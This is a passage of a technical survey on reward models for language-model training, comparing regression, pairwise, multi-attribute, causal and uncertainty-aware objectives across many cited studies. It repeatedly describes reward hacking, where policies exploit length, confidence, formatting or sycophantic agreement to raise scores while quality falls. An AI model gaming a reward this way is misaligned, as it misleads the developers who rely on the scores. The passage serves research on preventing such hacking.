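Absolute ratings are coarse. In 45.5% of HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one answer. Regression on helpfulness would train the model to score both answers equally. But the two kinds of label mostly agree, with an overall correlation of 0.90 between differences in helpfulness ratings and the strength of people's preferences.

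Both kinds are also noisy. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw preference strengths had a κ of 0.49, which rose to 0.84 after they filtered out divergent labels. The helpfulness ratings had a κ of 0.79. Discarding divergent labels is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figures are weak evidence of how consistently people judge answers.

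Human ratings are expensive too, and Zhang and colleagues describe HelpSteer2's several layers of human oversight as hard to extend to larger datasets. Language models can supply ratings cheaply, as they did for the 240,000 answers in UltraFeedback, but a reward model may inherit their biases. Zhang and colleagues point out that a regression model built on gemma-2B-it scored higher on RewardBench with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated answers (55.8) than with UltraFeedback (50.6). Their Mistral-7B model scored higher with UltraFeedback (76.3) than with HelpSteer2 (66.0), so human ratings don't always make up for a smaller dataset.

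Using several attributes also means choosing weights to combine them into one score, and the ratings don't determine those weights. Suppose answer A is rated 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and answer B is rated 3 for all three. If each attribute has a weight of 1, both answers score 9. Lowering the weight on verbosity puts A ahead, and raising it puts B ahead.

Wang and colleagues chose the weights for the five attributes by searching about four million combinations, with each weight ranging from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They picked the one that scored highest on RewardBench, the same benchmark they used to report their result.

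### Regression and comparisons on the same answers

The annotators who rated the HelpSteer2 answers also compared them, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* used the ratings and comparisons to test regression against pairwise ranking on largely the same data. All the reward models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The scaled loss multiplies the pairwise loss by the strength of the preference.

| Training | RewardBench average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
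|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Pairwise loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scaled pairwise loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Regression did better than the ordinary pairwise loss on hard chat and safety questions but worse on reasoning. Its lead over the scaled loss was 0.3 points, too small to mean much on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective matters less than whether it uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength. The four extra attributes didn't help, even with weights tuned on the benchmark.

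The regression models trained on more data than the pairwise models. They made two passes over about 20,000 rated answers, while the pairwise models made one pass over 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 answers. The pairwise dataset was smaller because the researchers had dropped pairs without a clear preference. A second pass made the pairwise models overfit.

The combined model was trained first to predict helpfulness and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues then moved its weights further in the direction they had changed during comparison training. The resulting model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024. This figure is somewhat optimistic because they used RewardBench scores to choose among saved checkpoints.

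A control experiment suggests why the combined model scored higher. Regression alone scored 93.0. Adding a second stage trained on the annotators' direct comparisons raised the score to 93.7, while using pairs derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings instead gave 92.9. The improvement therefore seems to come from information that the ratings lack, rather than from the pairwise loss itself. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pairwise model's widely spread scores produced very large squared errors when regression began.

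This comparison measured accuracy without any optimisation, so it doesn't show which objective is harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with the model that scored 94.1. The best policy raised the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 55.7 to 85.0. Its answers were 27% longer than the starting model's, but its win rate also rose on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length.

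There was no matching run with a regression reward model. The closest was a PPO run with an older regression reward model, whose policy scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, compared with 58.6 for PPO with the 94.1 model. The difference can't be attributed to regression, because the older reward model was trained from a different base model and was much less accurate on RewardBench, and its policy had one round of PPO instead of two.

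### Two heads on one representation

Zhang and colleagues train both objectives at once. Their Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model (SMORM), published in 2025 and presented by Zhang and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, puts a pairwise head and an attribute head on the same hidden state $\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\eta^{\top}(\phi_c-\phi_r)\big)+\big\lVert W^{\top}\phi-a\big\rVert^2.$$

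Here $\eta$ is the weights of the pairwise head, $W$ is the weights of the attribute head, and $a$ is the list of ratings. The two terms can use different datasets, so a developer can combine many cheap comparisons with a few expensive ratings. After training, the developer can take the score from the pairwise head (SMORM-F), the average of the attribute scores (SMORM-L) or the average of both heads (SMORM-M).

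Predicting correctness and coherence is meant to make the shared hidden state represent them, so that the pairwise head can rely on them instead of on shortcuts. But the rating loss doesn't act on the pairwise head's weights, so the head can still give most of its weight to verbosity, which the hidden state must also represent. GRM has a similar limitation because its text loss protects features but doesn't control how the reward head uses them.

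Joint training improved accuracy. With 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the pairwise head's RewardBench average rose from 64.2 to 71.0 for gemma-2B-it and from 68.5 to 77.8 for Mistral-7B. The attribute head gained more, rising from 66.0 to 79.9 for Mistral. With 400,000 comparisons and the UltraFeedback ratings, SMORM-F beat the best version of GRM by only 1.3 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Mistral.

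SMORM is also trained on ratings that the pairwise and GRM baselines don't use, so these gains may come partly from the extra labels as well as the objective. In a closer control, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback ratings and on pairs made from the same dataset. The pairwise model scored 52.9 on RewardBench and SMORM-F scored 56.4. This suggests that the joint objective itself can help, though both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

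### What SMORM's theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that a high pairwise score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. In symbols,

$$\bar r_{\text{attributes}}(x,y)\ \ge\ c\,r_{\text{pairwise}}(x,y)-\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that don't depend on the answer. The main assumption is a positive correlation: the features that separate preferred from rejected answers must also, on the whole, go with higher attribute ratings. If so, they argue, a policy can't obtain a very high pairwise score while neglecting the attributes.

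The assumption is plausible for ordinary answers, since people usually prefer answers that are more correct and helpful. But it concerns only the sum over all attributes. If the pairwise score has a covariance of 0.5 with verbosity and −0.1 with each of the other four attributes, the total is 0.1, so the assumption holds even though higher scores go with less correct, less helpful answers.

The correlation is also an average over the training data, and optimization pushes the policy toward answers where it doesn't hold. The inequality stays true for such answers only if the constant $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover the worst case. With $c=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=3$, a pairwise score of 10 guarantees only that the average attribute score is at least −1, which is below the bottom of the rating scale.

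Even a tight bound would apply only to the attribute scores that the model predicts. An answer containing a confident falsehood that both heads overrate satisfies the bound but is still bad. Both heads take the same hidden state as input, so they are likely to share such errors. The proof also replaces the pairwise loss with a squared loss, assuming that both losses lead to weights in the same direction, which isn't true in general.

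One of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments shows how the correlation can fail. They trained a policy against an ordinary pairwise reward model and scored its answers with SMORM's attribute head. Scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When they trained a policy against SMORM-F instead, all five scores rose. The second result is encouraging, but the attribute head isn't an independent measure because it shares its hidden state with the head that the policy was trained against.

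According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both heads as the data grows. This result relies on the assumptions that a single set of network parameters fits both kinds of label and that training finds it. The theorem concerns average error, which can fall while the reward model still overrates the rare answers that a policy finds.

### GRM, ODIN and SMORM on new prompts

The main experiment tested reward models on prompts from a source they hadn't seen. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on gemma-2B-it on the 80,000 Skywork comparisons. They also trained SMORM on the HelpSteer2 ratings of answers that appeared in those comparisons. The policy, also gemma-2B-it, answered prompts from Unified-Feedback. They ran PPO without a KL penalty on 20,000 of these prompts, and best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt on another 1,000. The baselines included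 GRM and ODIN, which trains separate heads for quality and length.

| Reward model | Gold score under best-of-n | Gold score under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Fell as n grew | Rose |
| ODIN | Rose modestly | Fell |
| Separately trained pairwise and attribute models, averaged | Rose, but stayed below the pairwise baseline | Rose |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Rose | Rose |

GRM and ODIN each resisted one kind of optimisation but not the other, so testing a reward model against only one kind isn't enough. ODIN's decline under PPO suggests that the policy could exploit features other than length.

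The two separately trained models did better than GRM and ODIN in both tests. Zhang and colleagues report that these models fell short of the pairwise baseline under best-of-n, which would mean the baseline also beat GRM and ODIN there. They attribute the shortfall to the weak attribute model, which they say lowered the average. This is plausible, since their Gemma attribute models scored close to chance on RewardBench.

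SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their first theorem. A simpler explanation may be that pairwise scores vary over a much wider range than attribute averages. The pairwise head would then largely determine SMORM-M's average of the two, and SMORM-M would pick nearly the same answers as SMORM-F.

With the larger Mistral-7B as the base model, neither the pairwise baseline nor GRM showed clear hacking on the new prompts, though SMORM still reached higher gold scores. The failures on new prompts may therefore occur mostly with small reward models.

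Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with reward models trained on Unified-Feedback. GRM's gold score rose quickly under PPO and then fell, whereas Yang and colleagues, who developed GRM, had reported a steady rise in a very similar experiment. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues trained their proxies on labels from the gold model, while Zhang and colleagues mention only training on a sample of the dataset. Independent runs with several random seeds would help settle the disagreement.

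Zhang and colleagues also make a weaker criticism of GRM, reporting that its RewardBench score varies between about 45 and 65 as the weight of the text loss goes from 0.01 to 10. In GRM's formula, the text loss has weight $\alpha$ and the pairwise loss has weight $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha=1$ removes the pairwise loss and $\alpha=10$ reverses its sign. If they used that formula, poor results at those settings were inevitable.

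### One gold model for both methods

The GRM and SMORM papers use the same gold model, policy model, prompt source and range of n. Any bias in the gold model could make both methods look more resistant to hacking than they are, so the two papers' rising gold curves aren't independent evidence that preserving or enriching the hidden state prevents hacking. Because both papers use the same gold model, it is unlikely to explain why their findings about GRM differ.

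As a second measure, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the final policies' answers to 500 Unified-Feedback prompts. The SMORM-F policy won 71% to 76% of comparisons with the pairwise policy, and 66% to 70% with the GRM policy. GPT-4o's verdicts don't depend on the gold model, but they may favor longer answers, because GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail and Zhang and colleagues didn't correct for length. A gold model trained on data other than Unified-Feedback would give a more independent check.

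### When one attribute is easier to raise

Zhang and colleagues argue for using several attributes on the grounds that a policy must improve all of them to get a high average. A plain average doesn't require this. With five attributes, raising verbosity from 2 to 4 adds 0.4 points to the average and lowering correctness from 4 to 3 subtracts only 0.2, so a policy can gain 0.2 points by writing a longer, less correct answer. SMORM-F avoids this trade because it doesn't average attribute scores, although its pairwise head may have learned a similar one.

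Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem in a model with two rewards, such as one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. The policy can pursue either. Pursuing brevity always earns its point, while pursuing correctness succeeds only some of the time. Let $\rho$ be the success rate of an attempt at correctness and $\eta$ the chance that an answer earns both points anyway. If the developer adds the rewards together, the brevity strategy earns more on average by

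$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.6$, brevity earns 1.10 points and correctness 0.74. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Li and colleagues prove that in an idealised form of GRPO, the policy eventually always pursues brevity, even if it starts out favouring correctness and both rewards are perfectly accurate.

They found the same pattern in real training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a brevity reward added to its correctness reward solved only 22% of mathematics problems within four attempts. Giving the brevity reward only to correct answers raised this to 58%, and the answers were still 44% shorter than those from training on correctness alone. A smaller weight on the easy reward only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

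The rewards in these experiments were mostly rules, such as whether an answer stayed under 200 tokens, so the results don't directly measure what happens with learned attribute scores. But a policy can also change verbosity more easily than correctness, and a developer could similarly make credit for style depend on correctness. With a learned correctness score, this would help only if that score were hard to exploit.

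Work on image generators also suggests that combining several rewards only partly prevents reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that adding a human-preference reward to one that checks for the requested objects delayed hacking and made it milder, but hacking still returned with long enough training. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that reward models that predict human preferences poorly are easier to exploit. If that holds for text, adding an attribute trained on a few thousand ratings could give the policy a new weakness to exploit.

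## Objectives that remove known shortcuts such as length and wording

A policy can still raise its score just by writing more, even when the reward model rates several attributes. A developer who knows of a shortcut such as length can address it more directly by training the reward model so that the score doesn't depend on it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes this aim as causal invariance, meaning that changing an attribute with no effect on true quality doesn't change the score.

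Some methods aim to stop a shortcut such as length from affecting the score, while others aim to remove the correlation between the two. If the longer answers in a dataset also tend to be better, a score that measures quality perfectly will correlate with length, even though padding an answer wouldn't change its score. Methods also differ in whether the developer has to name the shortcut.

### ODIN: one head for quality, one for length

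Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two linear heads on the same hidden state, one for a quality score $r^Q$ and one for a length score $r^L$. They apply the pairwise loss to the sum of the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\big((r^Q_c+r^L_c)-(r^Q_r+r^L_r)\big).$$

Nothing in this loss determines which head carries which information, so they add a length term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big|-\rho(r^L,\ell).$$

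Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score has a correlation of 1 with length and the quality score has a correlation of 0 with length. A further term, $|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular. Chen and colleagues normalise both vectors, because otherwise setting all the quality head's weights to zero could minimise the added terms. After training the reward model, they discard the length head and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

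The test of ODIN used a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of human-written dialogues. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 82.4% on the 66% of test pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one.

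These figures imply that the quality head still ranks the longer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. The correlation can still be zero because ODIN computes it across prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 0 and 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that score −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation across the four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores a point more. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the pairwise loss, so the reward model can remove the correlation this way without ranking any pair differently. Best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts would be a better target.

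Training with ODIN improved the policies. Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with many settings, plotted GPT-4's judgments of the answers against average answer length, and compared the best result for each reward model at each length. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's results were better than the baselines' with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm. The baselines were tuned with a larger search budget, which also covered reward clipping and a length penalty. In a small human study, eight students compared policies with similar answer lengths on 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN's answers, more clearly at greater lengths.

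Comparing policies at equal length largely removes the judge's length bias, but it also makes length the only measure of hacking, so a policy that exploits another feature could go unnoticed. When Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN on new prompts, its gold score fell during PPO.

### RRM: answers borrowed from other prompts

Length is easy to count, but a developer can't list every stock phrase, emoji and formatting habit that a reward model might pick up. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) treats all such features together. In its causal model, a preference label can result from how well each answer serves the prompt, or from artefacts, such as length or bold type, that depend on the answers alone, or from both. Ordinary preference data contains only answers to the given prompt, so it can't always show which of these led to the label.

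Liu and colleagues separate the two causes by mixing answers across prompts. For each prompt, they borrow the preferred and rejected answers from two other examples chosen at random. This gives 14 new pairs:

- Eight pairs set one of the prompt's own answers against a borrowed one. The prompt's own answer wins, even if it is the one people had rejected.
- Six pairs set two borrowed answers against each other, with a tie as the label.

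The loss is still the usual cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}=-t\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $t$ is 1 for a win and ½ for a tie. With $t=1$ it is the pairwise loss. The effective objective changes because training now averages this loss over different pairs.

Suppose exactly one answer in every pair contains bold type, and that answer wins 80% of the original pairs. A reward model that scores answers only by bold type has the lowest loss when it scores the answer with bold type $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ higher than the other. In the added pairs, the answer with bold type wins half the time. With 14 added pairs for each original one, answers with bold type win $(0.8+14\times0.5)/15=52\%$ of all pairs, and the score gap that minimizes the loss drops to 0.08.

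Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and added only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This filter favours pairs on which an artefact misled the model, so each added pair should do more to correct such errors. In the final set of 2.4 million pairs, the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

The paper claims to prove that the added pairs remove any causal effect of artefacts on the label. This claim is too strong, because none of the added pairs compares two answers that both address the prompt. A flexible network could fit every training pair and still reward bold type only when both answers are on topic. Experiments are needed to test whether training produces such a network.

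Liu and colleagues used a version of Gemma-2-9B that reads both answers at once and predicts which one people prefer. Mixing in answers from other prompts during training raised the model's RewardBench average from 80.6 to 84.2. Accuracy rose by 14 points on hard chat questions and 5 on safety, but fell by 4 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by artefacts. The tie labels may also have lowered reasoning accuracy, since labelling two off-topic derivations as tied when only one is correct trains the model to overlook correctness.

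The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0. For the DPO policies, each reward model scored five sampled answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair.

| Reward model | Policy | Length-corrected win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.9 | 50.1 | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.7 | 53.2 | 1,770 |
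| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5 | 57.6 | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 |

RRM's answers won more often than the ordinary model's even before the correction for length, although they were much shorter. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 widened the lead, adding 15 points to RRM's length-corrected win rate and less than 4 to the ordinary model's. Best-of-64 is still fairly mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 3.2. The tie pairs made almost no difference, so most of the benefit came from pairing on-topic answers with off-topic ones.

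### Penalising different scores for the same content

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench items in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or inserting irrelevant text. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy on the altered items. For example, correct answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions always end with the result in a box, while wrong ones end with it under an "Answer" heading, and swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

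To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each rated answer $y$ into $\tilde y$, and added a consistency term to the regression loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha=10$. A simpler option is to give the paraphrase the same rating and treat it as extra data. Writing $r$ and $\tilde r$ for the two scores, that loss is

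$$(r-s)^2+(\tilde r-s)^2=2\Big(\frac{r+\tilde r}{2}-s\Big)^2+\tfrac12(r-\tilde r)^2.$$

Extra data therefore also penalises disagreement between the two scores, but with a weight of ½ instead of 10.

The table compares standard training with the consistency loss, using the HelpSteer2 ratings. Each cell gives accuracy on the original items before the arrow and on the altered items after it.

| RewardBench subset | Standard | Consistency loss |
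|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, the consistency loss reduced the accuracy gap between original and altered items from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original items, while accuracy on the altered items rose by only 3.6 points. On safety questions, accuracy fell on both the original and the altered items.

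The effect carried over to alterations that weren't in the training data. For Chat Hard, the drop on alterations other than paraphrasing shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop on paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. The reward model evidently learned something other than how to recognise a paraphrase. The penalty may have made its scores less responsive to surface detail in general, which would also explain the losses on the original items, where small differences in wording can matter.

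Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, and to choose answers for fine-tuning a policy. A Llama-3-70B judge preferred the outputs obtained with the consistency loss to those obtained with the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. They report that controlling for length didn't change the overall result. They tested best-of-n selection only with 64 answers, so the results don't show whether the advantage persists under stronger optimisation.

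### Changing quality and keeping the rest

A paraphrase changes an answer's wording but keeps its quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also uses rewrites meant to change the quality and keep the wording. Its method, Crome, has Gemini 2.0 Flash list the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, and then rewrite an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The better version is labeled as preferred. If the rewrite changes little else, length and style barely predict which answer is preferred, and nobody has to list the shortcuts.

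Rewrites do change other things, though. A clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore places pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\lambda=1$. (The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, evidently a slip.)

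Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on UltraFeedback with each method. These are the RewardBench averages:

| Base model | Pairwise loss | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome's lead over RRM was largest on safety questions, at 6 to 11 points, while RRM did better on hard chat questions with the two larger models. In a version that reads both answers at once, Crome also ranked answers more accurately than RRM on 21 of 23 reWordBench alterations. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original items, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead already existed on those items.

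GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and the ordinary reward model chose in best-of-n sampling. At n = 4, it preferred Crome's choice in 28.1% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 13.9%. At n = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. The two models disagreed more often as n grew, but Crome won 67% of the decided comparisons at both values, so its relative advantage did not change with more optimisation.

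The strongest causal objective from 2026 uses a different signal. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how well an answer reveals the prompt it responds to. They train a linear decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, using four answers by different writers or models for each prompt. What these answers share should reflect the prompt, while differences in style should average out. With $s$ for the decoder's squared error, the reward model's loss is

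$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+k(s_c-s_r)\big).$$

This is a margin loss with margin $k(s_r-s_c)$. The loss requires a wider gap when the preferred answer reveals the prompt better than the rejected one, and allows a narrower gap in the opposite case. With Gemma-2-9B, the RewardBench average rose from 83.2 to 86.8. The training data differed from Crome's, so the two results don't show which method is better.

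The decoder favoured an original answer over a restyled copy 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues take the chance-level result as a sign that the signal adds something the labels lack. That result also weakens their assumption that preferred answers usually fit the prompt better. Safety is a clear exception, because a refusal reveals less about a harmful request than a compliant answer does. Lu and colleagues switch the margin off when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set threshold.

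### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Penalizing one shortcut may lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against a strong public reward model, subtracting up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

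Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, which reward models tend to favour. However, confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and the shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning. The penalty was applied during policy training, not in the reward model's loss. Still, a developer who monitored only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the run a success.

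They also prove that accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't rule out this outcome. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction, test answers and true quality scores, but different starting policies. Optimisation produces a real improvement in one case, an improvement with a new bias in another, a harmful new bias in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth. To tell these cases apart, researchers must examine the optimised policy's answers for quality and for features the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published works on bias mitigation they surveyed reports enough information to do this.

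Some evidence suggests that the broader methods resist shortcuts that nobody specified in advance. Liu and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data, then to some of the candidate answers in best-of-n sampling. RRM selected answers with this opening less often than the ordinary reward model did, although its training method does not target the phrase. The transfer results for the consistency loss and Crome also suggest this kind of resistance.

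These shortcuts are all surface features, but sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, depends on the prompt. Mixing answers across prompts doesn't target it, because moving a sycophantic answer to another prompt removes the agreement. Requiring consistent scores across paraphrases doesn't target it either, because a paraphrase of a sycophantic answer is just as sycophantic. InfoRM's bottleneck also doesn't require a list of shortcuts, but it can keep any that help predict the labels.

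Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that sycophancy persists in five public reward models, four of them recent. They used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues tried to remove several biases by finding the direction in the hidden state associated with each one and deleting the component along it. This reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but it couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

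Shortcuts can also be correlated with each other. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in their GRPO runs.

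### When length carries quality

Forcing a score to have no correlation with length penalizes longer answers if they are better on average. Let quality $q$ and length $\ell$ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation $c$. The closest score to $q$ that has no correlation with length is proportional to $q-c\,\ell$. With $c=0.3$, if two equally good answers differ in length by two standard deviations, the longer one scores 0.6 points less.

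Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were biased against long answers. The researchers had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. These reward models preferred the correct solution to a wrong one less often when the correct solution had been expanded. An older model had the opposite bias.

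A correction can also make scores look unbiased overall but leave them biased among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four recent reward models favoured shorter ones after the adjustment, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, the adjustment lowered best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

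Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a short and a long version of the same correct answer, so that length varies but quality doesn't. Deleting the direction they found this way brought the correlation within prompts close to zero on mathematics problems, and average best-of-64 accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same principle applies to format, but whether a format change affects quality can depend on the prompt. Turning a numbered list into a paragraph may not matter in an answer about history, but it makes the answer worse if the user asked for steps to follow while repairing a bicycle. A consistency loss that treats those two versions as equal would train the reward model to ignore something the user wanted.

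## Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Methods that remove shortcuts must first identify them, either by naming them or by rewriting answers. A developer could instead lower the score of any answer for which the reward model has little evidence. An ordinary reward model doesn't allow this, because it returns only a score, without indicating how much evidence supports it. It may give 4 points both to a clear explanation that resembles thousands of training answers and to a page of invented legal jargon unlike anything labellers compared. Reinforcement learning then rewards both answers equally, although the second score is far more likely to be wrong.

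### Disagreement and ignorance

A reward model can be uncertain because people disagree about an answer (aleatoric uncertainty) or because its training data contains few similar answers (epistemic uncertainty).

Suppose 1,000 people compare two poems and split evenly. The poems should get equal scores, and more votes won't change that. Any single label is unpredictable, but the scores are well supported, so they contain no error for a policy to exploit. Now suppose the training comparisons include no answers written as legal notices. The reward model has to extrapolate to score such an answer, and the score could be far too high. Penalising uncertainty caused by missing data would steer the policy away from poorly supported scores like this one, while penalising disagreement between raters would steer it away from contested subjects.

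The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) links each of the two kinds of uncertainty to a different reward model design. A variance that the model predicts for each answer measures ambiguity in the human data, while a probability distribution over the model's weights measures gaps in what it has learned. Some methods penalise both kinds. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that this reduced hacking incidents by 93.6%, but in grid worlds, which are much simpler than language.

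Even a perfect estimate of the uncertainty caused by limited data would miss some of a reward model's errors. If thousands of training comparisons favour longer answers, the data strongly support a length bias, so the model's estimated uncertainty about it should be low.

### A pairwise loss with means and variances

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM), extend the pairwise loss to scores with a predicted variance. Their reward head has two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of a standard deviation $\tau$, and the score is a normal random variable with that mean and standard deviation. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference of the means, and its variance is the sum of the variances. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over this difference $z$ gives the loss

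$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_c-\mu_r,\;\tau_c^2+\tau_r^2)}\big[\sigma(z)\big].$$

The average has no simple formula, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by drawing samples of $z$. When both variances are zero, the loss is the ordinary pairwise loss.

The table shows how variance affects a correctly ranked pair and a misranked one. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tau_c^2+\tau_r^2}$.

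| Gap between means | Combined standard deviation | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.49 |

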